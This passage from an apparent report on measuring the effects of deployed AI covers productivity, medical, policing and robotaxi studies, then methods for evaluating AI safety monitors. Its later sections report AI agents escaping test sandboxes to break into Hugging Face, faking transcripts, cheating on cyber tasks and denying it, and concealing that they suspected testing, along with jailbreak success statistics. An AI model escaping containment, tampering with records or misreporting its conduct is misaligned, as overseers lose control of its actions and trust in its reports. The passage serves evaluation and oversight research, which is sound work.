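### Is it wrong to make people wait?

The usual objection to these designs is that withholding a useful tool is unethical. Wilder and Zhou acknowledge that a partner organisation may find randomisation inappropriate, and recommend careful non-randomised designs for those cases. But they argue that researchers owe participants a study good enough to learn from, because field experiments affect the people in them.

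The objection that a staggered rollout deprives some offices of help assumes that the tool is useful, which is often the point in dispute. Claimants whom Michigan's system wrongly accused of fraud would have been better off in an office that was still waiting for it. Staggering a rollout also often adds no delay. If the agency has only enough engineers to install the detector in two offices a month, some offices have to wait anyway, and a lottery is at least as fair as starting with the offices whose managers complain the most.

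When an organisation could give everyone the tool at once, a staggered rollout does delay the expected benefit, and that loss can be compared with the value of what the organisation would learn. Suppose that a sepsis alert has a 70% chance of saving one life a month in each of ten hospitals and a 30% chance of causing two extra deaths a month in each, perhaps by drawing nurses away from other patients. The expected gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 lives per hospital per month. A rollout over six months delays the average hospital by three months, so it saves about three fewer lives in expectation across the ten hospitals. If the trial reveals that the alert is harmful and the hospitals turn it off, that prevents 20 deaths a month. Because the chance of harm is 30%, the expected benefit is six lives a month for as long as the alert would otherwise have stayed on.

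This calculation assumes the trial can detect the tool's effect. If the trial has too little power, it delays the benefit and the hospitals learn almost nothing, so the objection is stronger against a small trial than a large one. The objection is also strong when the benefit is already clear, as when the rate ratio exceeds the threshold of 10 that Glasziou and colleagues proposed. In that case, the hospitals should turn the tool on immediately.

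The standard stepped-wedge design ends with every group exposed to the tool, which is an ethical problem if the tool turns out to be harmful. The organisers can reduce the risk by setting stopping rules in advance and checking the results before each new group starts.

Taking a tool away from people who rely on it, as in the stepped double wedge, is harder to justify, because the skilling effect may be negative and patients or claimants would then be harmed. An organisation could withdraw the tool only for short periods, or have staff work through old cases without it so that no one is at risk. The results from old cases might be less realistic, but they would still show whether staff could cope if the tool failed.

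## What controlled comparisons of deployed AI have found

Researchers have run controlled comparisons of AI tools in call centres, offices, software companies and hospitals. Most of the tools had some effect, but it was often smaller than their best cases would suggest, and sometimes it was not the effect the buyer wanted.

### Support agents and office workers

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents who got a conversational AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

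The employer could truthfully describe a trainee who caught up with her colleagues in weeks, and a critic could truthfully describe a veteran whose answers got worse. A call centre staffed mostly by veterans should expect a gain of less than 15%, and one that is always training new people should expect more. The gains were also largest for relatively rare problems, which agents had less practice in solving. Rare problems make good anecdotes, so stories from this call centre would probably overstate the typical gain.

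Office work has no unit of output as simple as a resolved issue. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft. Sixty-six large firms recruited 7,137 workers, and half of the workers got access for six months. The researchers had Microsoft's records of how long people spent on each activity, but couldn't see what anyone wrote.

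Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of about 11.7. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. Time in meetings did not change significantly, even though people used Copilot most in meetings.

The 3.6 hours is the effect of access divided by the rise in regular use, which must have been about 36 percentage points. This calculation attributes the entire saving to regular users. But a worker who opened Copilot in a third of the weeks probably saved some time too, and if so, the true figure for regular users is below 3.6 hours.

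About 57 of the workers with access (1.6%) used Copilot every week, enough to supply the success stories for a marketing brochure. About 360 never opened it. Workers used it in 75% of weeks on average at the firm with the highest use and in 6.3% at the firm with the lowest. A worker's firm predicted their use much better than their earlier work habits did, so a case study of one enthusiastic firm is weak evidence about use at another.

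Regular users gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time and may have finished their documents 5% to 25% faster, but they did not write significantly more documents. The trial therefore shows that people spent less time on email, but not that their firms got more done. It may also understate the tool's later effects, because the typical worker with access had only one close colleague who also had it, and more than two people are needed to change how a team runs its meetings.

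### Developers who felt faster

Both of those studies used records of what people did, but many success stories about AI at work rely on users' own estimates of the time they saved. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how accurate such estimates are. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one.

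The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside economists predicted a 39% reduction, and outside machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

These 16 programmers would presumably have given favourable and honest testimonials. They couldn't make themselves look more productive by splitting one job into three, because they described each task before the coin toss. They still reported their own times, though Becker and colleagues also had screen recordings of much of the work.

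The slowdown is less certain than the gap between belief and measurement. METR's 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzed the same data with a different method for small samples and got an interval that just includes zero. It also notes that "19% slower" and "24% more hours" are both correct summaries of the data, depending on whether one averages proportional changes or hours.

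The reanalysis also estimates limits for the share of tasks on which AI helped, which no experiment can observe directly. Each programmer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so the data are consistent with AI having sped up as few as 2.6% of the tasks or as many as 82.1%. Even the lower limit is about six of the 246 tasks. A vendor could have published several true accounts of programmers finishing sooner with AI, even though AI slowed programmers down on average in the trial.

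### Why the follow-up was harder to run

That trial used AI models from early 2025, which are long out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

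Both intervals include zero, but METR's main warning is that the true saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason, and one of them finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

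Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on 30 of them and does nothing for the other 70. Her true saving is 15%. If she withholds the 30 from the trial because she would hate to do them by hand, the measured saving is zero. This selection effect biases the result in the opposite direction from the benefits agency's, because the programmers removed their best cases while the agency picked its best ones.

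In its February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that newer models materially speed up programmers and that its own trial method was no longer reliable. Many people now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

One way around this is to compare people using different AI models, so that nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot that METR described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make the same AI training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

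Nobody could withhold a task in this design, and nobody had to give up AI. But the counterfactual is now an older AI model, so the 1.8 measures how much the newer model adds over the older one, not how much either adds to a person working alone. The figure also comes from a single task with an unusually clear score.

### When a company sets a target

Companies rarely choose at random which employees use AI, and some order their staff to use it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, 2.09 times as many. The company could have announced that AI had doubled its engineers' output and cited accurate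 figures.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. They used difference-in-differences, since developers had started using AI at different dates, and their main estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the doubling reached everyone at once in early 2026. The researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused, because they can't separate the effects of better models, automated reviewers and anything else that changed in those months.

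Even the 1.5 estimate depends on the method. Two stricter estimators, one of them Callaway and Sant'Anna's, found gains at adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these figures are too low because the estimators attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to the tools. They may be right, but no estimator can settle the question because the company's developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. A success story would feature a heavy user, who may have used AI so much because she was already busy and productive.

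A target like this also encourages people to inflate the count. He and his colleagues looked for signs of that and found few. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have made it shorter. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled most of the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure would miss slow damage such as code that nobody understands any more.

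This company was close to a best case because it gave its staff unlimited AI budgets and had plenty of new code, where the gains were largest. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern across 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different dates. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to finished software. With AI agents, this was because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

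A second company, which makes medical devices in China, set a target for use of the tool itself. It gave about 5,000 employees an internal AI assistant, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required 200 queries a month, with a fine for people who repeatedly fell short. Within three months, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once.

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined the queries employees submitted to the assistant. Of the employees who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity surged toward the end of the month, and 31% of the queries either repeated an earlier one word for word or had nothing to do with work.

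The company later halved the target, and its branches applied the change on different dates, so Gong and colleagues could compare them. Employees in branches with the lower target submitted about 29 fewer queries a month, and repeated or off-task queries made up 90% of the drop. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, but this figure is less certain than those on queries because it comes from only eight branches, whose local managers had some say in when to switch. The study doesn't measure the assistant's value, because every branch kept it. But it does show that a count of queries can reveal little about how well employees perform, since they submitted fewer and did at least as well.

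### Petitions that read better

Organisations usually want outputs such as longer documents, more code and more queries as a means to some other result. On Change.org, a petition website, researchers could measure both the outputs and the results they were meant to produce.

In 2023 an online petition platform added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used Australia as the comparison, after checking that petitions in all four countries had followed similar trends before the tool arrived. They had registered the main analysis in advance.

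The tool made the typical petition 54 words (49%) longer, with harder and more varied vocabulary. It also made petitions more alike. Independent raters judged petitions from the AI period to be clearly better written and more persuasive than the earlier ones.

Readers did not respond any better. The researchers' main measure of success was modest: whether a petition got a supporting comment within 30 days. The share that did fell by 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. The data are therefore consistent with harm, no effect, or at most a small improvement. The share of petitions that reached ten signatures did not improve either.

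Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who had written more than one petition. Among those who got access to the tool between their first and second, the odds of receiving a comment fell by 25%. The odds also fell, by about 18%, among people without the tool for either petition. The researchers read the 25% fall as a sign that AI made things worse, but that reading is weak because the intervals around the two figures overlap almost entirely.

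Before the tool arrived, longer petitions with a richer vocabulary did better. The tool made petitions longer and their vocabulary richer, but the link between these features and success then weakened or reversed. Corpus and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their data can't separate. People may feel less attached to a petition they didn't write and so do less to spread it. If so, good writing had been a sign of a committed author, and the tool improved the writing without increasing the commitment. The drafts may also have lacked substance, or readers may have suspected that a machine wrote them.

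Change.org could easily have found success stories for its AI tool. Petition writers declare victory on about 1.4% of petitions, sometimes without a single signature. At that rate, the 42,111 petitions from the eleven weeks would include about 580 victories. The researchers estimate that people with access used the tool for more than half of their petitions, so a few hundred of those victories would probably have involved it and could be presented as stories about AI helping ordinary people change their communities.

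### Breast screening in Sweden

Medicine has some of the best evidence, partly because medical researchers are used to running large trials. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious spots for them, according to Lund University. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading and excluded 19 from the analysis, according to HealthDay (2026).

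Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final screening results in *The Lancet*. The rates per thousand women in Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply roughly these counts:

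| | Women | Cancers found at screening | Cancers found between screenings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported reading | 53,043 | 339 | 82 | 421 |
| Standard reading | 52,872 | 264 | 93 | 357 |

Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening (339 of 421), compared with 73.8% for those without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, and AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and it did.

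In the table's counts, AI-supported reading found about 75 more cancers at screening than standard reading, but only about 11 fewer turned up in the following two years or so. The two groups were alike at the start, apart from chance, so the other 64 or so need explaining. Some were presumably slow tumours that standard reading would have caught at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others may never have caused trouble, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

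The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't show which of these possibilities is true, because every extra cancer found at screening raises the percentage, whether or not it would ever have harmed anyone. If the number of cancers found between screenings had stayed at 93, the percentage would still have risen to 78.5%. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

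A hospital's success story would be about a woman whose tumour the AI marked. Standard reading would have been expected to find about 264 cancers in a group of that size, so up to three in four such stories could be about a tumour that two radiologists would have caught anyway. Measuring the radiologists' time saved doesn't require guessing what would have happened without the AI, and for a country short of radiologists, that saving may be the trial's most valuable result.

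It is less clear how far this extends to other hospitals. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of work up to 2025, notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown that AI increases detection. The review advises caution about the larger gains reported in before-and-after audits of screening programmes.

Sánchez reports a similar gap between finding and benefit in colonoscopy, where software highlights growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it, mostly because they found more small ones. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Neither trial measured cancer. In a before-and-after study, doctors detected adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had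 the software, but in only 22.4% when they worked without it after getting used to it. The drop could be the loss of skill that a stepped double wedge would measure, but a before-and-after study can't exclude other causes.

Open-ended diagnosis has gone less well. In a randomised trial with written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 92%, but the figure would mislead a hospital that planned to have its doctors use the model and make the decisions themselves.

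### Gunshot sensors in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones with software that recognises gunfire and alerts the police. Its maker, SoundThinking, promotes it with accounts of officers reaching wounded people when nobody had called 911. Such cases are good evidence that the system can lead police to victims, since the officers would have had no other reason to go there.

Chicago installed gunshot-detection sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts on different dates. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares used this staggered rollout to study how police responded to ordinary emergency calls. In districts with the sensors, dispatchers sent officers about a minute later, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later. Officers were also 9% less likely to make an arrest. The delays were longer when fewer officers were on duty, which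 is consistent with the same officers answering both the sensor alerts and the calls.

Chicago's Inspector General reviewed 50,176 gunshot alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of them. This share doesn't measure the system's precision, because a shooter can leave no evidence. Officers still spent time on the other 91%.

A story about a rescued victim leaves out these effects, because the people who waited longer for an officer don't know that the sensors contributed to the delay. The comparison measures delays and arrests but not deaths, which are so rare that a rollout in 12 districts is probably too small to show whether the sensors saved more lives than were lost to the delays.

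### Driverless taxis and the choice of benchmark

Nobody has randomly assigned journeys to human drivers and to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Safety comparisons therefore depend on an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles. They reported that Waymo had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than estimated for human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

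Critics dispute what belongs in the human benchmark. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. Waymo also chooses its cities and roads, and in its early years it did not carry paying passengers on motorways. The human average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, and cars of every age.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these choices matter. Suppose Waymo's cars have 0.8 injury crashes per million miles and police records show 2.4 for human drivers, so Waymo has 67% fewer. If the police never hear about a third of human injury crashes, the true benchmark is 3.6 and Waymo has 78% fewer. If the fair comparison is with sober, alert people in new cars, and they crash half as often as the average driver, the benchmark is 1.8 and Waymo has 56% fewer. All three comparisons favour Waymo, but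 the differences would matter to a city choosing between robotaxis and a campaign against drunk driving.

In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo avoided part of the problem by comparing insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent car models, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. Waymo's staff took part in both analyses, and the company has an interest in the result, but errors in the benchmark would have to be very large to reverse these findings.

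There is much less data on deaths. Crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. If the rate is 1.09, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Until then, a video of a robotaxi swerving around a child and a report of one killing somebody are about equally poor evidence about whether robotaxis kill people less often than human drivers do.

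### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Design and size | What changed and what didn't | What a chosen story would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Staggered introduction, 5,172 agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour; little gain for the best agents | Every agent improves as much as a trainee |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (Dillon and colleagues) | Randomised, 7,137 workers, 66 firms | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week; no significant change in meetings | Everyone saves as much as the weekly users |
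| Coding, early 2025 (Becker and colleagues) | Randomised by task, 16 programmers, 246 tasks | 19% more time per task | AI saves a fifth of the time, as its users believed |
| Coding, late 2025 (METR) | Randomised by task, 57 programmers, over 800 tasks | 18% and 4% less time, both uncertain and probably too low | Large savings, perhaps correctly, on tasks that people withheld |
| Target for code changes (He and colleagues) | Staggered adoption by choice, 802 developers | About 1.5 times as many changes; load per reviewer doubled | AI doubled output |
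| Target for AI queries (Gong and colleagues) | Staggered cut in the target, about 5,000 employees | 30% fewer queries, mostly useless ones; sales up 7% | High use means the tool is working |
| Online petitions (Corpus and colleagues) | Three countries against one for eleven weeks | Longer, better-rated text; no more comments or signatures | AI helps campaigns win |
| Breast screening (Gommers and colleagues) | Randomised, about 106,000 women | 80.5% of cancers found at screening against 73.8%; 12% fewer between screenings, not significant | Each marked tumour is a life saved |
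| Gunshot sensors (Topper and Ferrazares) | Staggered rollout, 12 of 22 Chicago districts | Officers reached other emergencies nearly two minutes later | Alerts save lives at no cost |
| Driverless taxis (Kusano and colleagues) | No trial; 56.7 million miles against a human benchmark | 85% fewer serious crashes, with the benchmark in dispute | One avoided crash, or one collision, settles the matter |

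## Claims made for AI safety tools

AI companies use AI to catch misbehaviour by their own models and users. Most of the evidence for these tools comes from individual cases and test scores, with few comparisons like those researchers have run in call centres and hospitals. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody yet understands their effectiveness and limits well.

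The tools do different jobs. A monitor reads what an AI agent writes and does, and alerts staff if something looks wrong. A misuse classifier looks for users who want help with something harmful. An alignment audit checks, usually before release, whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Interpretability tools try to read a model's internal activity directly, instead of relying on what the model writes.

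### What developers claim

Some claims for AI safety tools are reports of problems that a tool caught. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an interpretability tool made of two language models. The first turns a snapshot of a model's internal activity into text. The second tries to rebuild the snapshot from that text alone, and the two train together until the rebuilding works well. Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these case studies with other methods, which matters because the training doesn't explicitly reward the text for being true. The cases show that the tool can find such beliefs, but not how many it missed.

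Other claims are about the share of cases a tool catches. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia, et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after replying. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

The rarest and most valuable claim about a safety tool is that harm is lower because of it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor would have "paged our security team more than a day before" the break-in. This claim is counterfactual, since the monitor was not running at the time, and it concerns a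 single incident.

A company may also report only that it uses a tool. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had turned towards work that could help safety within 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic presumably finds them useful, which is some evidence that they work but doesn't show how much they catch.

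### 78% of what?

The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, not recall. Suppose everything that classifier flags is misuse, but it flags only half of all misuse. Self-assessment then catches 39% of all misuse, plus anywhere from none to all of the half the classifier missed, so its recall could be anywhere from 39% to 89%.

Anthropic set the method to a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, in a million conversations of which 1,000 are harmful, a tool that catches 780 of the harmful ones would also flag 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The method also gives each conversation a priority score, so reviewers can start with the worst. If the stronger classifier decides what counts as harmless, some of the false alarms may be real misuse that it overlooked. Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale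 misuse that other methods had not identified. This is better evidence than an ordinary success story because the other methods were already in place, so it suggests that self-assessment added something to them.

Success rates also depend on whether they count attempts or people. Gray Swan, a security start-up, runs public competitions in which people try to get models past their safeguards. One set of figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 26 models, on which participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. A developer could say that the safeguards stopped 97% of attacks, although 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, got through at least once. If every attempt had the same independent 2.8% chance, almost anyone who tried 160 times would have succeeded, and the average participant made over 1,200 attempts. So a minority of participants were presumably much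 better at this than the rest, and a company worried about a skilled attacker should care more about them than about the average attempt.

### Counting the misses with a random check

The direct way to measure recall is to read a random sample of what the tool let through. Suppose a monitor processes 1,000,000 transcripts, the written records of what AI agents did, and flags 200 of them. Reviewers find that 50 of the flags are right, so its precision is 25%. They then draw 20,000 of the 999,800 unflagged transcripts at random, read them, and find 4 real cases. The estimated number of misses is

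(4 ÷ 20,000) × 999,800 ≈ 200

and the estimated recall is

50 ÷ (50 + 200) = 20%

The estimate is rough because it rests on only four cases. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average in samples of this size is 1.09 to 10.24 cases, which implies between about 54 and 512 misses and recall between 9% and 48%. Even the upper end of that recall range would refute a company's claim that its monitor catches most cases.

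Even if the reviewers had found no missed cases in the 20,000 transcripts, that would have been weak evidence that the monitor catches most of them, because the problem is so rare. If the monitor had missed 150 cases, its recall would be only 25%, but there would still be a 5% chance that none of them appeared in the sample. To estimate the number of misses to within about a fifth, the reviewers would need to find around 100 of them, which means reading half a million transcripts.

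Reading only the most suspicious unflagged transcripts saves work and is good for finding cases, but it gives only a minimum for the number the monitor missed. Estimating a maximum requires a random sample. Suppose the monitor scores every transcript, and reviewers find 160 real cases in the 10,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. Since the monitor caught 50, its recall is at most 50 ÷ 210, or 24%. If the reviewers then read another 10,000 drawn at random from the remaining 989,800 and find none, there could still be up to about 297 more misses, and recall could be as low as 10%.

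Reviewers make mistakes too. If they misjudge one harmless transcript in 10,000 as a real case, about two of the four cases they found are not real, and recall is 33% instead of 20%. A second person can easily correct this by rereading the four transcripts. Cases that reviewers overlook are harder to correct. If they recognise only half of the real cases they read, the monitor missed about 400 and its recall is 11%.

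AI agents may also have tampered with the records. METR, the evaluation organisation that had tested programmers' productivity, helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Henry reports that METR found agents had successfully faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The faking it found was all small in scale, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. An audit should therefore also use records that the agents can't edit, such as network logs kept on another machine.

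Random audits also take a lot of time. Reading 20,000 transcripts at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours. If the transcripts are customers' conversations, the audit also intrudes on the privacy of people who did nothing wrong. A company can have another AI model read the transcripts first, but that model may miss the same things as the monitor.

### Planted cases

Testers can also insert cases whose answers they already know. If they plant 100 transcripts of misconduct and the monitor flags 90, its recall on such cases is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 95%. This test takes little effort and works even when real misconduct is rare, and testers can repeat it every week to check whether the monitor has got worse.

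Planted cases can cover only the kinds of misconduct people have thought of. The monitor with 20% recall in the random audit could easily score 90% on planted cases, for example if a tenth of real misconduct resembled them and the monitor caught 90% of that tenth but only 12% of the rest. When the two numbers differ this much, the planted cases are too easy or too narrow, and the random audit is more reliable.

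One remedy is to put serious effort into making the planted test cases difficult. Anthropic used to rely largely on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic aimed to build an internal method at least as good as all the bounty participants combined. It compared an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and marked the goal as completed in October. Hundreds of outsiders are a demanding benchmark, but Anthropic judged the comparison itself.

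Test runs that people have already checked by hand can serve the same purpose without anyone inventing the misconduct. AISI gave five models cybersecurity tasks and looked for cheating, such as searching online for the answer or attacking systems outside the task. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) says that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. AISI then tried two obvious ways to detect cheating, asking the model whether it had broken the rules and reading its written reasoning. Both missed some of the cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models did not admit it when asked. A developer whose monitor depends on a model's own account can't assume that the monitor has high recall.

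Planted cases are especially useful for alignment audits because auditors usually find little, and how reassuring that is depends on how often they would find a problem if there were one. Suppose that before the audit there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous goal. If the auditors would find such a goal 60% of the time, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, and the chance falls only to about 4%. If they would find it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Auditors can estimate their detection rate by investigating models that colleagues have deliberately trained to misbehave, which researchers call model organisms.

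Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their translation tool on an intentionally misaligned model. AI agents equipped with the tool investigated the model more successfully than agents with other tools, sometimes without access to the data that had made it misbehave. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) includes model organism trials alongside its alignment audit, and discusses whether deception could have distorted the findings. But a goal that researchers put into a model in a few days may be easier to find than one that emerged by itself over months of training. The 95% is therefore probably an upper limit.

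### Silent running

In silent running, a new tool processes real traffic beside the existing checks, but the people who handle incidents don't see its alarms, which a separate group reviews later. Suppose that over three months the existing checks catch 40 real cases and the new monitor catches 45, including 30 of the same ones. The company could truthfully say that the new monitor caught 45 cases, but the existing checks missed only 15 of those, and switching off the old checks to save money would lose 10.

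The overlap also gives an estimate of what both missed, much as outside tips can be used to estimate a company's recall on misuse. The new monitor found 30 of the old checks' 40 cases, or 75%. If the 45 cases it found in all are also 75% of the total, there are about 60 cases. The two systems found 55 between them, so both missed about five. This assumes that the two work independently, which is generous. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and two monitors built from the same model tend to miss the same things. In that case, both missed more than five cases, perhaps many more.

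Silent running leaves the old checks on, so nobody has to go without protection. But it can't show what staff would do with the alarms, or whether users and agents would behave differently if they knew about the tool. If reviewers find a serious attack in progress, they will have to step in, so the organisers should write the rule for doing so beforehand and count those cases separately.

OpenAI's claim about the Hugging Face break-in is based on a kind of silent running after the fact, in which a company runs its current monitor over old records. This is quick and uses a real incident, but the company already knows what happened and may have improved the monitor with that incident in mind. The claim would be much stronger if OpenAI also reported how often the monitor would have paged the security team on ordinary days in July. The team would probably have looked at the crucial page if they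 were getting two a week, but at forty a day they might not have reached it until after the break-in, much as hospital staff left most sepsis alerts unacknowledged.

Critics have drawn an equally hasty conclusion in the other direction. Henry describes a talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany said the incident had "disproven" containment and monitoring. Henry replies that a monitor that was not running can't have failed. He is right about the monitor's ability to detect, but the company failed to run it, and a buyer or regulator should care about both. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that outside evaluators working inside a developer test claims about coverage (where the monitor runs) and capability (what it detects) separately. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of this approach with OpenAI. A monitor that catches 90% of cases but runs on 60% of the company's agents catches 54%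 overall, if cases are equally common across agents.

### Switching off one layer at a time

Developers usually put several safeguards on top of each other and call it defence in depth. To find out what one of them adds, testers can send the same attacks at the system with that layer on and then off. Suppose they make 1,000 attacks on a system protected by the model's own refusals and by a misuse classifier:

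| Layers switched on | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Refusals only | 100 |
| Classifier only | 200 |
| Both | 60 |

The developer can truthfully say that the classifier stops 80% of attacks. But when refusals are already on, adding the classifier reduces the number of attacks that get through from 100 to 60, so its marginal contribution is 40 attacks. If the two layers failed independently, only 20 attacks would get past both. The actual number is higher because some features of an attack, such as an unusually clever disguise, help it get past both layers.

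The classifier is still useful as a backup, because either layer alone would have stopped 760 of the attacks. A new trick could make the refusals fail overnight, and a one-day test with a fixed list of attacks doesn't measure the value of having a second layer when that happens. Real attackers also adapt to the layers they meet. Switching a layer off and replaying old attacks therefore usually understates that layer's effect, since people designed those attacks with it in place.

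Testers should do this away from the public. AISI runs some of its tests with safeguards off, although for another reason. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), three OpenAI models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. Both of the newer models succeeded. AISI notes that the results don't show what the models would do with safeguards on, as they are in public use. The test therefore gives the top row of the table for one kind of attack. To learn how much harm the safeguards prevent, someone would have to repeat the test on the same network with them on.

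### Staggering a tool across teams

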